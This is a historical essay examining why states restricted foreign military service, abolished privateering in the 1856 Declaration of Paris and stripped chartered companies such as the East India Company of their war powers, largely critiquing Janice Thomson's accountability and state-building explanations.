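Britain faced the same problem on land when Simón Bolívar recruited between 5,000 and 6,000 Britons for the war against Spain (Thomson, p. 88). Britain had promised in an 1814 treaty not to aid the rebels, but a royal proclamation of 1817 failed to stop the recruiters. In 1819 the government proposed to replace some old, severe penalties for serving foreign rulers with a ban that covered both sides.

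In the June 10 debate recorded in Hansard, the minister Frederick Robinson argued for the bill by saying that Spain would have just cause for war if Britain did not do its utmost to keep the treaty. He reminded the House that Britain had made similar complaints to the United States in 1794. The Americans responded with a three-year act, then renewed it at Britain's suggestion.

Robinson swore that the bill was not a response to Spanish demands, but his opponents did not believe him. According to Hansard, another member recalled in 1823 that the foreign secretary had told the House in 1819 that Spain had expressly asked for the bill. The bill also went against some British commercial interests. Colonel Davies, an opponent, claimed that Buenos Aires bought more than £2 million of British goods a year, while Spain bought no more than £400,000.

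Fear of Spanish power can't explain this, because Robinson admitted that Spain might be too weak to fight. He worried more that nobody would trust British treaties if Britain broke this one for money. Weak states had the most obvious reason to restrain their citizens, but a strong state might also do so if it wanted others to follow the same rule.

Sir James Mackintosh replied that Britain could be perfectly neutral by repealing the old penalties and letting Britons join whichever side they liked. This would have been as impartial as forbidding them to join either side, so a wish to be impartial does not explain why ministers chose prohibition, although the treaty with Spain could.

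Mackintosh also traced the old penalties to the 1730s, when supporters of the exiled Stuart dynasty were entering foreign armies. If he was right, Britain's earlier restrictions had more to do with rebellion at home than with staying out of foreign wars.

Members gave other reasons for keeping the law when the Commons debated repeal in 1823 and voted it down by 216 to 110. Admiral Sir Joseph Yorke worried that the navy would run short of sailors, since 300 had just left Liverpool for the Brazilian fleet. Another member feared that returning soldiers might join an insurrection or help to set up a despot. George Canning, the foreign secretary, cared much more about ships than about soldiers. He took the American policy of 1793 as his model and did not want the country "sneaked into a war" by raiders fitted out for gain.

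Hudson Gurney voted against repeal but disliked that the act allowed Britons to serve abroad with a royal licence. He objected on grounds of accountability, since he thought the licence made the government an accessory to their service.

Most of the states that restricted foreign service let the executive authorise exceptions (Thomson, p. 96). A new British act in 1870, quoted in The London Gazette on August 12, made it an offence to serve without the Queen's licence in the forces of a foreign state at war with a state friendly to Britain. These laws took the decision to fight abroad away from individuals, but governments could still license private violence.

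### Were the laws about neutrality or state-building?

Thomson counts 49 states that passed permanent restrictions on foreign military service between 1794 and 1938 (p. 81). She considers two explanations. The first is that states copied the American rules because countries at war had come to expect them of neutrals. The second is that governments wanted more authority over their own people, partly because they were forming mass national armies and claimed the sole right to their citizens' service (pp. 84–86).

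She tests the first explanation by checking when the laws were passed. If states passed them to protect their neutrality, they should have done so when a war made it urgent. Only two of the twenty Latin American states, Ecuador and Honduras, legislated during a war on her list. Three more did so within a year or two of one, which leaves fifteen unexplained (pp. 85–86).

Nine of the laws, not the five she counts, came during or near a war by her own standard of "a year or two". Her list of wars includes the Chaco War between Bolivia and Paraguay, which ended in 1935, and Colombia and Cuba both legislated in 1936. El Salvador's law of 1904 and Venezuela's of 1912 each came two years before a war on the list.

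The corrected count still does not support the neutrality explanation, because the listed wars were so frequent. The table uses Thomson's dates to compare the laws with all the years from the first law, in 1826, to the last, in 1936.

| Timing | Laws, out of 20 | Share of laws | Share of all years, 1826–1936 |
|---|---|---|---|
| During a listed war | 2 | 10% | 33% |
| During one, or within a year of it | 7 | 35% | 52% |
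| During one, or within two years of it | 9 | 45% | 68% |

If the states had passed their laws on random dates, about seven would have been passed in wartime. Thomson is right that these wars did not prompt most of the laws.

But her list covers only wars in the Americas and the two world wars. It leaves out the Franco-Prussian War, which prompted Britain's act of 1870, and the Spanish Civil War, which prompted a Canadian act in 1937, though these distant wars attracted volunteers too.

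A bigger problem is that a prudent government worried about neutrality would pass its law in peacetime rather than wait for a war. In 1793, American prosecutors had no statute to use against Henfield, and Congress was not due to meet until December.

Thomson objects that a state concerned only with neutrality could have passed temporary laws (p. 85). If Robinson described the American act correctly, it was temporary at first and became permanent later, so a lasting law can grow out of a short-term worry about one war.

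The laws' content is probably better evidence than their dates. Thomson classifies ten of the twenty Latin American laws as wholly or partly "general", meaning that they banned acts that might provoke another state to retaliate (pp. 80, 82), which is close to a definition of entanglement.

Some states may have adopted the restriction when they did because they were already rewriting their criminal law. Chile adopted a new penal code in 1874, Brazil in 1890, Argentina in 1921, Peru in 1924 and Colombia in 1936. If legislators added the restriction as part of these revisions, we can infer little about their motive from the date.

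Thomson prefers the state-building explanation, and some of the laws support it. France, Belgium, Costa Rica and several other countries threatened to take away the nationality of people who enlisted in a foreign army (p. 88). This penalty punishes disloyalty but does little to reassure a foreign government that has already suffered an attack.

Thomson does not test the state-building explanation against the dates, and it would fit them poorly. More than half of the Latin American states waited over sixty years after independence before they legislated, and Colombia waited 117. Thomson says these states acted because they were weak, as the United States had been in 1793 (p. 88). Weakness may also have delayed them, but a new government that badly needed this authority would hardly choose to wait a century for it.

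Thomson finally combines the two explanations, arguing that neutrality gave governments an accepted reason to impose controls they wanted anyway (p. 88). This is plausible, and it would explain why a rule that began with foreign complaints spread to countries that had received none. It is also hard to disprove, since laws passed in wartime and in peacetime would both fit it. For the United States and Britain, cabinet papers and debates show that fear of foreign wars came first. For most of the other 47 states, she gives the dates and wording of the laws but little evidence of what legislators were thinking.

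### The price of the *Alabama*

During the American Civil War, seventy years after Genet landed at Charleston, the United States was the injured party. The Confederacy found few shipowners willing to risk privateering, so it turned to purpose-built raiders with naval crews. British shipyards supplied several of them, including the *Alabama*. According to Steven Wills of the Center for Maritime Strategy, British lawyers argued that Britain was not responsible, because the ships took on their guns outside British waters.

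*English Neutrality*, a pamphlet on whether the *Alabama* was a British pirate, drew on America's own history, quoting the cabinet's decision of August 1793 and Jefferson's letter to Hammond. Washington had accepted a duty to compensate Britain for losses to raiders from American ports, so Britain could hardly deny that it owed the United States the same duty.

American politicians talked of $2 billion in damages, or of taking Canada instead. In 1871 Britain and the United States agreed to arbitration, and to a rule that a neutral must use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out such ships in its territory. In 1872 the arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million. The British government paid the award without any contribution from the shipbuilders who had profited from the contracts.

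No other episode shows so clearly how much accountability could cost a state. But the award came two years after Britain's stricter act of 1870, so it cannot explain that act. Thomson attributes the act to the government's "unfortunate experience" in the Civil War and to the outbreak of the Franco-Prussian War (p. 81). The American claims were still unsettled in 1870, so ministers knew Britain might have to pay, but not how much.

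The changes in the law fit this account. The act of 1819 had banned equipping and arming ships for foreign wars, and the new act also banned building them. Its ban on enlistment was narrower than the old one, since it covered only service with states at war with a friendly country. Ministers who mainly wanted authority over British subjects would have had little reason to narrow it.

The *Alabama* is weaker evidence about why states gave up their own privateers. Renouncing privateering meant giving up a weapon, but Britain could tighten its law on shipbuilding without losing one, because it had not commissioned the *Alabama* and gained no prizes from her raids.

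Britain also had a selfish reason to accept the new rule. It had the largest merchant fleet in the world, and in its next war an American shipyard could have built the same kind of raider for the other side.

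## The treaty ban on privateering in 1856

In 1856 Britain signed away its right to commission privateers so that other countries would sign away theirs. Its motive was strategic advantage rather than fear of blame, since it had commissioned no privateers for forty years and had nothing recent to answer for. A state with this motive gives up a weapon because its rivals need it more, even if its own privateers have caused it no trouble. It considers how much harm its rivals' privateers could do, and whether giving up its own will get those rivals to do the same.

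### What neutrals got by complaining

Neutral governments complained about privateers for a century before the ban. Frederick the Great won compensation by seizing the Silesian loan, and protests during the Seven Years' War led to tighter rules, but Britain kept commissioning privateers.

Privateers were often doing what their government wanted. The British navy had made it so hard for French ships to reach France's colonies that France opened the colonial trade to the neutral Dutch. In 1758 Britain announced what became known as the Rule of 1756. Under this rule, a trade that a country closed to foreigners in peacetime stayed closed to them in war, so British captors could seize the Dutch ships. Yeneroğlu and Budak (2024), in *American Foreign Policy and the Maritime Declaration of Paris (1856)*, report that British privateers had earlier brought 153 French and 35 neutral ships before the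 prize courts. In 1758 they brought in 128 French and 130 neutral ships, so the neutral share rose from 19 to 50 percent. A ban on privateers would not have helped the Dutch much, since the navy could have enforced the same rule.

In 1780, after Britain had seized two Russian ships carrying hemp and flax and held them for a year, Catherine II of Russia declared that neutral ships could trade freely along the coasts of countries at war, and that enemy goods aboard them were safe from seizure. She made an exception for contraband, the war supplies that a neutral may not carry to either side, but did not count shipbuilding materials as contraband. Denmark, Sweden, Austria, Portugal, Holland and the Two Sicilies adopted her declaration and agreed to defend it by force if necessary (Thomson, p. 70). This league, the Armed Neutrality, led Britain to apply the Rule of 1756 less strictly.

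The neutrals revived the league in 1800, but it fell apart the next year, after Britain destroyed the Danish fleet and assassins killed the Russian tsar. In a convention of June 1801, Russia stopped insisting that a neutral flag protected enemy goods. In return, Britain agreed that privateers would not search neutral merchant ships sailing in convoy. Thomson says that Britain also gave up the Rule of 1756 (p. 70). If so, the concession was not permanent. Piggott (1919), in *The Declaration of Paris 1856*, shows that the British government included the rule in a draft of its policy towards neutrals in 1854 and removed it only after France objected.

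Even complaints backed by warships, then, only limited what privateers could do, and a later British government could try to take the concessions back.

### The bargain at Paris

When Britain and France entered the Crimean War as allies in 1854, they had contradictory rules about seizing merchant cargoes. Britain's rule depended on who owned the goods, while France's depended on who owned the ship.

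| Cargo (other than contraband) | Britain's traditional rule | France's traditional rule | 1854 compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy goods on a neutral ship | Seize | Spare | Spare |
| Neutral goods on an enemy ship | Spare | Seize | Spare |

Each country waived its own kind of seizure, but only for that war. On April 16, 1856, at the peace congress in Paris, Britain, France, Russia, Prussia, Austria, Sardinia and Turkey made the arrangement permanent. Their Declaration of Paris had four points (p. 71):

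1. Privateering is abolished.
2. A neutral flag protects enemy goods, except contraband.
3. Neutral goods, except contraband, are safe on an enemy ship.
4. A blockade is binding only if the blockading force can really prevent access to the coast.

Countries that were usually neutral had long wanted Britain to stop taking enemy goods off their ships, and Britain wanted to abolish privateering. Count Walewski, who presided over the congress, proposed a single package of four points that included both. The signatories agreed that nobody could accept only part of it, and they promised not to make any future agreement on neutral rights that left out one of the points.

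The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had explained Britain's interest to Queen Victoria on April 5. Britain had the most sea trade for privateers to attack, and its navy, the largest in the world, could do anything British privateers would do. He also said that in the last war with France, French privateers fitted out in foreign ports had seriously damaged British trade even while the French navy was stuck in harbour (pp. 72–73). In the passage Thomson quotes, he does not mention misconduct by British privateers or foreign claims against Britain.

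British privateers also had less to gain than before. Yeneroğlu and Budak quote the historian Paul Kennedy, who observed that many of the places whose trade these privateers used to raid, such as Mauritius, Ceylon and Trinidad, had since become British.

It is harder to say how much Britain sacrificed. A critic in the House of Lords complained that earlier statesmen had considered the right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships the mainstay of British naval power (p. 71). The foreign secretary, Clarendon, wrote to Walewski on April 11 that all the English lawyers opposed giving up the right permanently. But Piggott shows that Clarendon had privately wanted a permanent change since early 1854 and had told a friend so. If this is right, Clarendon demanded something in return for a concession he already wanted to make.

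Most of the other signatories gave up little. Russia, Prussia, Austria and Sardinia had no tradition of privateering, and France, which had the second-largest navy, relied on it less than before (p. 73).

### Was the United States the target?

Lemnitzer (2013), in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, argues that in 1856 privateering was still the "linchpin" of American strategy for a war with Britain. The United States had a small navy but the world's second-largest merchant fleet, and shipowners could easily convert their ships into privateers. War was a real possibility because the two governments were quarrelling over Central America and over British attempts to recruit soldiers in the United States.

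Lemnitzer's best evidence comes from the British cabinet's discussions, which Yeneroğlu and Budak summarise. Ministers talked mainly about how the Americans would react. They were almost sure the Americans would refuse to sign, but expected them to give in once the rest of the world had signed. Only one minister said Britain should get American consent first, and the others ignored him. The secretary of war predicted that the Americans would be "isolated on a point in which the whole civilized world will be against them" (p. 75).

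A treaty that bound only its signatories could still be aimed at a country that had not signed it, because privateers needed friendly ports for repairs, supplies and shelter for their prizes. If neutral countries shut their ports to an American privateer hunting off Ireland, it had to sail every prize back across the Atlantic and might lose it to a British warship on the way. Lemnitzer argues that the Declaration ended privateering by closing most of the world's ports to privateers.

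The rule against accepting only part of the package also blocked an American plan. By 1854 the United States had treaties with about twenty countries under which a neutral flag protected enemy goods, and none of these treaties banned privateering (p. 73). That year it signed another with Russia and invited all other states to join. Britain advised those states to refuse unless the treaty also banned privateering. *‘Catching Brother Jonathan in the Trap which He Laid for Us’* (Lemnitzer, 2014) uses an old nickname for the United States. The trap was presumably America's own campaign for neutral rights, which Britain had tied to a ban that the Americans did not want.

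Past experience gave Britain some reason to worry about American privateers, who probably couldn't have won a war against it but could have made one very expensive. In the War of 1812, according to Yeneroğlu and Budak, they captured more than a thousand British vessels, about four times as many as the American navy, and pushed insurance rates as high as 30 percent. But three-fifths of their voyages yielded nothing, and a British blockade cut American trade to 11 percent of its 1811 level. In the 1850s, a sailing privateer could still catch most merchant ships, which relied on sail, but it would have struggled to escape one of the new steam warships.

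Calling the United States the "target" of the Declaration may still be slightly too narrow. Palmerston's example was French privateers, which the Declaration also removed. Britain wanted every possible enemy to give up privateering, and the United States was the one most likely to need privateers and least likely to agree to give them up.

### The American counter-proposal

Secretary of State William Marcy replied in July 1856 with a letter to the French minister in Washington. The United States also sent the letter to every other government at the congress except Britain's.

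Marcy wrote that large permanent navies were expensive and a danger to civil liberty, so a country that did without one needed privateers in wartime. He described a war between two countries with equal trade and unequal navies. If neither could use privateers, the stronger navy would seize the weaker country's merchant ships, and the weaker country could do little in return. He also did not accept that privateers were uniquely greedy, and Crawford quotes his reply that naval crews shared prize money too. The American government also saw no difference in principle between accepting volunteers for an army and accepting them at sea (p. 177).

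Marcy then offered to give up privateering if navies also stopped capturing private property at sea. The United States and Prussia had already promised in a 1785 treaty that, in a war between them, neither would seize the other's merchant ships or commission privateers against them, though they dropped the promise when they renewed the treaty in 1799. James Buchanan, then the American minister in London, had made a similar suggestion in 1854 in response to a British proposal for a treaty that would have punished privateers' captains and crews as pirates.

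Thomson describes Marcy's proposal as a way for states to keep privateers but limit them to attacking state property (p. 75). Very few owners would have sent out a privateer on those terms, because the profit came from capturing merchant ships. Marcy's plan would probably have ended privateering too, and because it would also have restricted navies, it was a more drastic reform than the Declaration.

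Thomson is still right that the Declaration was not the only possible outcome. She says twenty other states supported the American position (p. 75). According to John Hattendorf's review of *Power, Law and the End of Privateering*, a campaign by the business community of the German port of Bremen nearly left Britain isolated.

Britain's response to Marcy's plan helps to separate the possible motives. Lemnitzer's research suggests that Britain was going to reject the plan, which would have stopped most captures by warships as well as by privateers. If Britain had mainly wanted fewer disputes over captured ships, it should have liked the plan. The Declaration, by contrast, deprived Britain's enemies of privateers while letting the Royal Navy go on seizing their merchant ships.

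Britain never had to answer, because Buchanan suspended the talks after becoming president in 1857. Lemnitzer says Buchanan would not consider giving up privateering until the American fleet was as large as the British one. So the American government, like the British, judged the ban by its own naval strength.

### The gain from other states' restraint

The inequality used earlier for the decision to license, V − K > q × r × C, leaves this motive out. It compares the value of private force, less the cost of supervising it, with the expected cost of being blamed. It ignores what rivals do. Suppose that G is what a state gains when others give up privateering, minus anything else that the treaty makes it concede. The state should then keep its right to license only if

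V − K > q × r × C + G

If licensing privateers is no longer profitable, the right to do so is worth little, and the state should sign whenever G is above zero. The invented numbers below show how two countries with a lot of trade could disagree about the treaty.

| Country | Net value of licensing (V − K − q × r × C) | G if the treaty bans only privateers | G if navies must spare merchant ships too |
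|---|---|---|---|
| Strong navy | −20 | 50: signs | −40: refuses |
| Weak navy | 30 | 10: refuses | 50: signs |

A country with a strong navy gains a lot from a ban on privateers, which are the main threat to its trade. It loses from the wider rule because its warships can no longer capture enemy merchant ships. A country with a weak navy saves few of its merchant ships by banning privateers, since enemy warships will still capture them.

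This also explains why Britain wanted a treaty. A government that fears blame for its own privateers can remove that risk by ceasing to license them, even if no other state does the same. But it can get G only if other states stop too, and they have little reason to promise that unless they get something in return. The earlier fall in British privateering can explain why Britain no longer used its right to license privateers after 1815, but a formal renunciation was worth negotiating only for something like G.

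### Who signed, and whether they complied

By March 1858, 42 of the 46 states invited to join the treaty had done so (p. 75). This number overstates how much states gave up, because at least fifteen of the 42, including Bavaria, Saxony and Switzerland, had no sea coast. Their signatures were useful to Britain mainly because each one made the United States look more isolated.

The other four were the United States, Spain, Mexico and Uruguay. Uruguay had agreed, but its legislature still had to ratify the decision. Spain and Mexico accepted everything except the ban on privateering, which Spain accepted in 1908 and Mexico in 1909 (pp. 75, 177). All four had coastlines and much weaker navies than Britain, as one would expect if states decided on the basis of strategic advantage.

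The American Civil War reversed the United States' position on privateering. In 1861 the Confederacy began commissioning privateers, and the federal government, now the stronger naval power, offered to join the Declaration without conditions. It hoped to oblige Britain and France to treat the Confederate privateers as pirates (p. 76). *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation* describes the offer as the secretary of state's first attempt to get definite European support for the North.

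The United States' attempt to join the ban failed because Britain and France had already recognised the Confederacy as a belligerent, which gave it the usual rights of a party to a war. They would let the United States join but would not apply the ban to the current war, so the Americans withdrew the offer. The North had also threatened to treat captured privateersmen as pirates but executed none of them.

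In 1856, the American government defended privateering as the weapon of countries with small navies. Five years later, it changed its position when it faced an enemy with a smaller navy than its own. This reversal is some of the best evidence for the strategic advantage explanation.

The ban still applied only between states that had signed it. When Chile, which had signed, fought Spain in 1865 and 1866, other states accepted that Chile could commission privateers, because Spain had not given up privateering (p. 76). If states had come to regard privateering as wrong in itself, Spain's refusal to sign should not have mattered.

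Prussia tested the ban in 1870, when it went to war against France with a much weaker navy. Lemnitzer (2014), in *‘Announcing Our Withdrawal from the Declaration’*, cites a royal decree of July 24 for a volunteer naval force, which would hire private ships and put their crews under naval discipline. France asked Britain whether this was privateering under another name. The British government's lawyers saw "substantial differences", partly, it seems, because the state would command and pay for the ships. Prussia had at first forbidden attacks on private property, but it dropped that rule in January 1871 (p. 178). It never formed the force, so nobody found out whether the hired ships would have behaved differently from privateers.

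In 1898 the United States announced that it would follow the Declaration in its war with Spain, although it had never signed. Spain kept its right to commission privateers but said that for the time being it would use merchant ships as auxiliary cruisers under naval control (p. 76). Thomson could not find out why both countries refrained from privateering, though she found hints of British pressure (p. 178).

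States have a good record of complying with the ban, but complying was not very hard. Lemnitzer thinks the ban was meant for a war between Britain and the United States, and the two never fought each other after 1856. Prussia's plan and Spain's cruisers also suggest that states still wanted to use private ships in war, and that the ban gave them a reason to put those ships under naval command first.

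### What entanglement still explains

Fear of entanglement played a part in the ban. In early 1854 the French government learned that Russia was asking for American consent to issue letters of marque to American citizens. Russia's fleet was no match for the combined British and French navies, but American sailors could have attacked allied trade worldwide. Clarendon raised the danger with Buchanan in March. Piggott found no record that any American accepted a Russian commission.

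American neutrality law already gave Britain some protection by prohibiting such ventures. But John Mason, the American minister in Paris, pointed out that his government would struggle to enforce the law along such a long coast without the public's help. He suggested that if the allies respected neutral trade, American merchants could profit safely and would want to help. Some historians think this argument persuaded Britain to accept wider neutral rights. But as Yeneroğlu and Budak note, Lemnitzer shows that Britain had accepted them before Mason presented his memorandum.

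In Thomson's argument, entanglement gives a state a reason to restrain its own people. But in 1854 Britain was worried that Americans would accept Russian commissions to attack British ships. It could have demanded compensation from Washington afterwards, much as the Americans later did from Britain over the *Alabama*, but by then its merchants would have lost their ships. The Declaration dealt with the source of the problem, because Russia signed it and so gave up the right to offer such commissions, whether or not the United States ever joined.

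Accountability may have influenced France more directly. Thomson quotes a legal scholar's suggestion that, after decades of claims over its privateers' captures, France may have decided it would rather save the money (p. 177). This would fit her general argument, but it is a guess about French motives, and Thomson says it isn't clear why Walewski proposed the Declaration (p. 73).

There is better evidence that neutral states feared being drawn in. Sweden and Denmark announced on January 2, 1854, more than two years before the ban, that they would not admit privateers to their ports in the coming war. Britain and France had not yet joined the fighting. Other neutrals closed their ports later that year, some of them under British pressure. European states also closed their ports to Confederate privateers in the American Civil War, although Lemnitzer thinks that by then they mainly wanted to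 see privateering abolished. If closed ports made the ban work, fear of entanglement probably helped end privateering by making neutrals unwilling to shelter the ships. There is much less evidence that this fear persuaded the governments that had commissioned privateers to stop.

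## The chartered companies' loss of their war powers

Some chartered companies could start wars on their own, so we would expect them to have entangled their governments more often than privateers did. They fought other Europeans for two centuries, often while their home states were at peace with the victims. Governments mostly tolerated these wars. When they took away the companies' powers, they were usually reacting to a debt, a revolt or a rival's expansion, and seldom to a foreign complaint about company violence.

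### Company wars in peacetime

Charters usually forbade a company to attack another Christian ruler without permission, but several companies did so anyway (Thomson, p. 61). The English East India Company attacked Portuguese Hormuz in 1622 after the shah of Persia asked for help. In return, the company demanded half the spoils, half the port's customs duties and permanent exemption from customs (p. 63).

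The directors of the Dutch East India Company opposed any truce with Portugal, arguing that the company had grown rich by fighting the Portuguese. The Dutch government agreed to a truce in 1641, but the company kept attacking Portuguese posts in Asia for a year after ratification. A company fleet finally enforced the truce, and its commander made his colleagues pay damages for the delay. After another peace treaty, the company conquered most of the Malabar coast in south-west India. (Thomson dates the treaty's ratification to 1622, apparently a misprint for 1662.) When Portugal protested, the company offered to return the towns for more money than Portugal could pay (p. 62).

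The Dutch and English companies also fought each other. In 1623 the Dutch governor of Amboina, an island in what is now Indonesia, executed ten Englishmen for allegedly plotting to seize his fort. The Dutch did not compensate the victims' families until 1654 (p. 60).

In India, the British and French states drew their companies into war at least as clearly as the companies drew in the states. When Britain and France went to war in 1744, both companies wanted to keep the East neutral, as they and the Dutch had done earlier in the century. The naval commanders refused, partly because they hoped for prize money (pp. 62, 64). The two states made peace in 1748, but a year later the companies were fighting again by backing rival candidates to govern parts of southern India. The directors in Europe, exasperated by the cost, ordered a settlement, which the companies reached in 1754 (pp. 64–65). Srivastava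 (2022), in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, reports that the companies negotiated secretly, divided territory and exchanged prisoners and deserters. The companies went back to war in 1756 because the Seven Years' War had begun in Europe.

### Why governments tolerated company wars

Thomson argues that states took two hundred years to treat the companies as a problem because the companies operated outside the European state system (p. 141). American filibusters, by contrast, attacked Spain and the Latin American republics, and states treated them as a problem from the start. This may explain why European governments cared little about the companies' Asian victims, but not why they tolerated attacks on the Portuguese, the Dutch and the French, whose governments could complain in Europe.

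Distance probably helped. Srivastava notes that a letter from London to India and the reply took about ten months, long enough for a company to start a war and agree peace terms. A government that learned of a war so late could do little except bargain over the results. The injured state was also often in a poor position to complain. Portugal was weak, and the Dutch and the English each had a company that behaved in much the same way.

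Governments also had no good substitute for the companies. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, argue that seventeenth-century rulers lacked the money and officials to trade and conquer across oceans. Older partnerships raised money for a single voyage, but a company's shareholders kept their money invested for years. This allowed the company to survive a few disasters and pay for its own forts and warships. In Asia, Portugal relied on state officials, who served three-year terms and often used them to enrich themselves. It lost many of its strongholds there to the Dutch company.

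A company could also beg favours from an Asian ruler without humiliating its king. David Armitage, reviewing Phillips and Sharman's work in the TLS (2021), adds that companies offered more deniability than states and made useful scapegoats.

For a long time the companies were very valuable and the chance of serious punishment was low, so a government could know all about the dangers of company wars and still renew the charter.

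### How Parliament took over the East India Company

The English East India Company lost its powers over ninety years, in these main steps (Thomson, pp. 100–102):

| Date | What changed | Immediate occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1767 | The company agreed to pay the government £400,000 a year | It had begun taxing Bengal, and Parliament wanted to recover the cost of helping in its wars |
| 1773 | Parliament placed a governor-general over the company's Indian territories | The company could not make the payment and needed a loan of £1.4 million |
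| 1784 | A government Board of Control began supervising the company's civil and military affairs | The directors had refused to dismiss the governor-general |
| 1813 | Parliament declared British sovereignty over the territories and limited the company's monopoly to tea and the China trade | The charter came up for renewal |
| 1833 | Parliament ended the monopoly and told the company to wind up its trade | The charter came up for renewal again |
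| 1858 | The Crown took the territories and all remaining powers of government | Revolt had broken out in India the year before |

The dispute began with the East India Company's conquest of Bengal. The company defeated the province's ruler in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect taxes there. Robert Clive, who had led the conquest, told Parliament in 1769 that the company had twenty million subjects, fifty thousand soldiers and an income of more than £5 million a year.

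Some politicians argued that British subjects could acquire territory only for the nation. The company replied that it merely collected taxes on behalf of the emperor, to whom it paid rent (p. 100). In 1767 Parliament took the £400,000 without settling the question.

Within a few years, wars, corruption and the loss of American tea sales to Dutch smugglers had pushed the company into a financial crisis. Srivastava puts the government's rescue at £1.5 million and writes that the company had borrowed from it before without accepting supervision. This time the prime minister, Lord North, attached conditions. Parliament resolved that the company's military and civil powers belonged by right to the state, and the directors answered that they would rather refuse the money. North then decided not to press the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the company's monopoly in place, because Britain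 received its share of Indian wealth mainly through the company's trade.

In 1782, Parliament and the East India Company's directors quarrelled over who could dismiss Warren Hastings, the governor-general. Parliament told the directors to remove him for imprisoning an Indian ruler. The directors agreed in August but changed their minds in October, when he was gaining ground in a war against the Marathas, a major Indian power. Two years later, Parliament created the Board of Control. Its six members approved the company's political decisions and could send orders to India in the company's name (p. 101).

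The act of 1784 also forbade the company to pursue schemes of conquest, but the company fought Mysore, in southern India, from 1789 to 1792 and again in 1798 and 1799. Parliament had gained authority over the company's wars without ending them, which was a poor result if the aim was to keep Britain out of trouble.

The company stopped trading after 1833, so its army no longer served a private trade. For its last twenty-five years in power, the company was the agency through which Britain governed India (p. 102).

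### Did other states force the change?

Thomson says that international politics "played the key role" in raising the question of the company's sovereignty (p. 101). Her evidence is that British diplomats struggled to explain who ruled British India. The company held Bombay under the English Crown, Madras by grant from Indian rulers and Bengal by conquest. In the Carnatic, in the south-east, it exercised power through Indian rulers who kept their titles. Lord Cornwallis complained in 1786 that this system complicated every negotiation with foreign nations. Britain's peace treaties of 1763, 1783 and 1802 all avoided the issue. Parliament asserted sovereignty in 1813, and France and the Netherlands recognised it in treaties the next year (pp. 101–102).

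This is reasonable evidence about the declaration of 1813, but it doesn't show that foreign governments were holding Britain accountable. Britain wanted them to accept its title to land that its company had conquered. Thomson writes that the companies became a problem "not because they exercised violence" but because their sovereignty affected the balance of power (p. 144). This differs from her argument about mercenaries, and it would apply even to a company that had never attacked anyone.

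Her account of India also offers little support for her claim that Britain ended the companies in response to "threats and demands from weaker states" (pp. 105–106). The French signed the treaty of 1814 after losing a long war, so they could hardly threaten Britain over Bengal.

The dates also pose a difficulty. Britain had avoided the sovereignty question in three treaties over four decades, so the diplomatic problems caused by leaving it open were evidently tolerable. Parliament gained authority over the company's wars in 1784, twenty-nine years before it claimed the territory, and the company kept its army for forty-five years after the claim.

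Foreign opinion did influence the company earlier, but it encouraged concealment. Clive advised the directors to rule Bengal behind an Indian nawab, or governor, so that other Europeans would not take offence or withhold payments. James I's advisers had recommended similar deniability in Virginia, but in Bengal the company was the one hiding behind someone else.

Insolvency fits the timing of the first steps much better. The company's wealth drew Parliament's attention in 1767, and its debts gave Parliament leverage in 1773. But insolvency alone doesn't explain why Parliament wanted control, since Parliament could have lent the money on the old terms or let the company fail. By then the company governed millions of people, and British politicians had come to regard it as a permanent source of public revenue (p. 100). This gave the government a reason to supervise the wars that consumed the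 company's income.

Free traders probably deserve most of the credit for ending the English East India Company's monopoly. Thomson attributes the company's demise to opponents who got the monopoly revoked (p. 99), but she also writes that "European statesmen", not domestic political actors, delegitimated private violence (p. 105). These cannot both be the main explanation of what happened to the company. The free traders' success also does not explain why the company lost its army, because it continued to govern India, with its army, after it had stopped trading.

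The revolt of 1857 explains the final step. It began as a mutiny among the company's own Indian soldiers. The company had lost control of them, and Parliament did not need a foreign complaint to act. But the company had already lost its trade and much of its independence. A similar revolt in 1757 would probably not have had such a simple constitutional result, because Britain then had no administration in India ready to take over.

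### Companies that could not pay for their wars

Phillips and Sharman offer a more general explanation centered on money. A company could profit from ports and sea routes but struggled to profit while governing large populations. From the mid-eighteenth century, European wars spread across the world more often, and the Mughal Empire, which had sheltered the English company, fell apart. The companies raised bigger armies and taxed more people to pay for them, but the costs exceeded the income. Meanwhile, European states became better able to govern distant territories themselves.

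For most of the eighteenth century, the Dutch East India Company spent more on administering its territories than it earned from trade. The Dutch revolutionary government dissolved it in 1796 and took over its lands and debts (Thomson, p. 97). The company could no longer afford its wars, so the Dutch did not need to see them as a diplomatic problem to end them.

Rival states contributed to these debts. A review of the pair's book *Outsourcing Empire* in Connections notes that the French were the first to build up armies and territory in India, and that the British copied them even when doing so was unprofitable. French competition therefore helped end the English company's independence. This differs from accountability, which would have required France to make Britain answer for what the company did.

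Thomson's best example of a company destroyed by diplomacy is the Dutch West India Company. In a peace treaty of 1661, the company gave up its claims to Brazil for eight million guilders, and it went bankrupt in 1674 (p. 98). But it had already lost Brazil in war. Phillips and Sharman add that the Dutch refounded the company in 1674 on the basis of the slave trade and that it fought in West Africa in the 1690s. The Dutch government had rescued the company in Brazil and seen it collapse, yet it allowed a successor to fight. This counts against the idea that governments gave up licensing once they understood its consequences.

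In the late nineteenth century, when European states were competing for colonies in Africa and the Pacific, Britain, Germany and Portugal again chartered companies to govern territory. Some of the new charters copied the old ones word for word. The German companies in Africa and New Guinea and the British company in East Africa failed within a few years. Others, such as the British South Africa Company, survived but lost money.

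Governments created new chartered companies in the decades after 1870, which suggests they had not concluded by then that such companies were illegitimate. In their article, Phillips and Sharman say the old model had become unworkable rather than unthinkable. If so, it had earlier fallen into disuse more than it had lost legitimacy.

Their book seems to give ideas a larger role. According to Connections, it argues that states of this period wanted companies to pay for empire but refused to share their own rights of war and diplomacy, because people had come to see public authority as belonging only to states. A review from the Independent Institute emphasises the book's point that, under international law, uniform rules made for states replaced the companies' special bargains with local rulers. These arguments are compatible with the article if governments stopped seeing companies' independent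 power to make war as legitimate while they still accepted company rule.

### The Hudson's Bay Company and the United States

The Hudson's Bay Company lost its powers because of a foreign threat, but the threat had little to do with the company's violence. Its worst fighting in the nineteenth century was with a Montreal rival, the North West Company, and ended when the two merged in 1821 (Thomson, p. 60). Both companies belonged to British subjects, so there was no foreign state to pacify.

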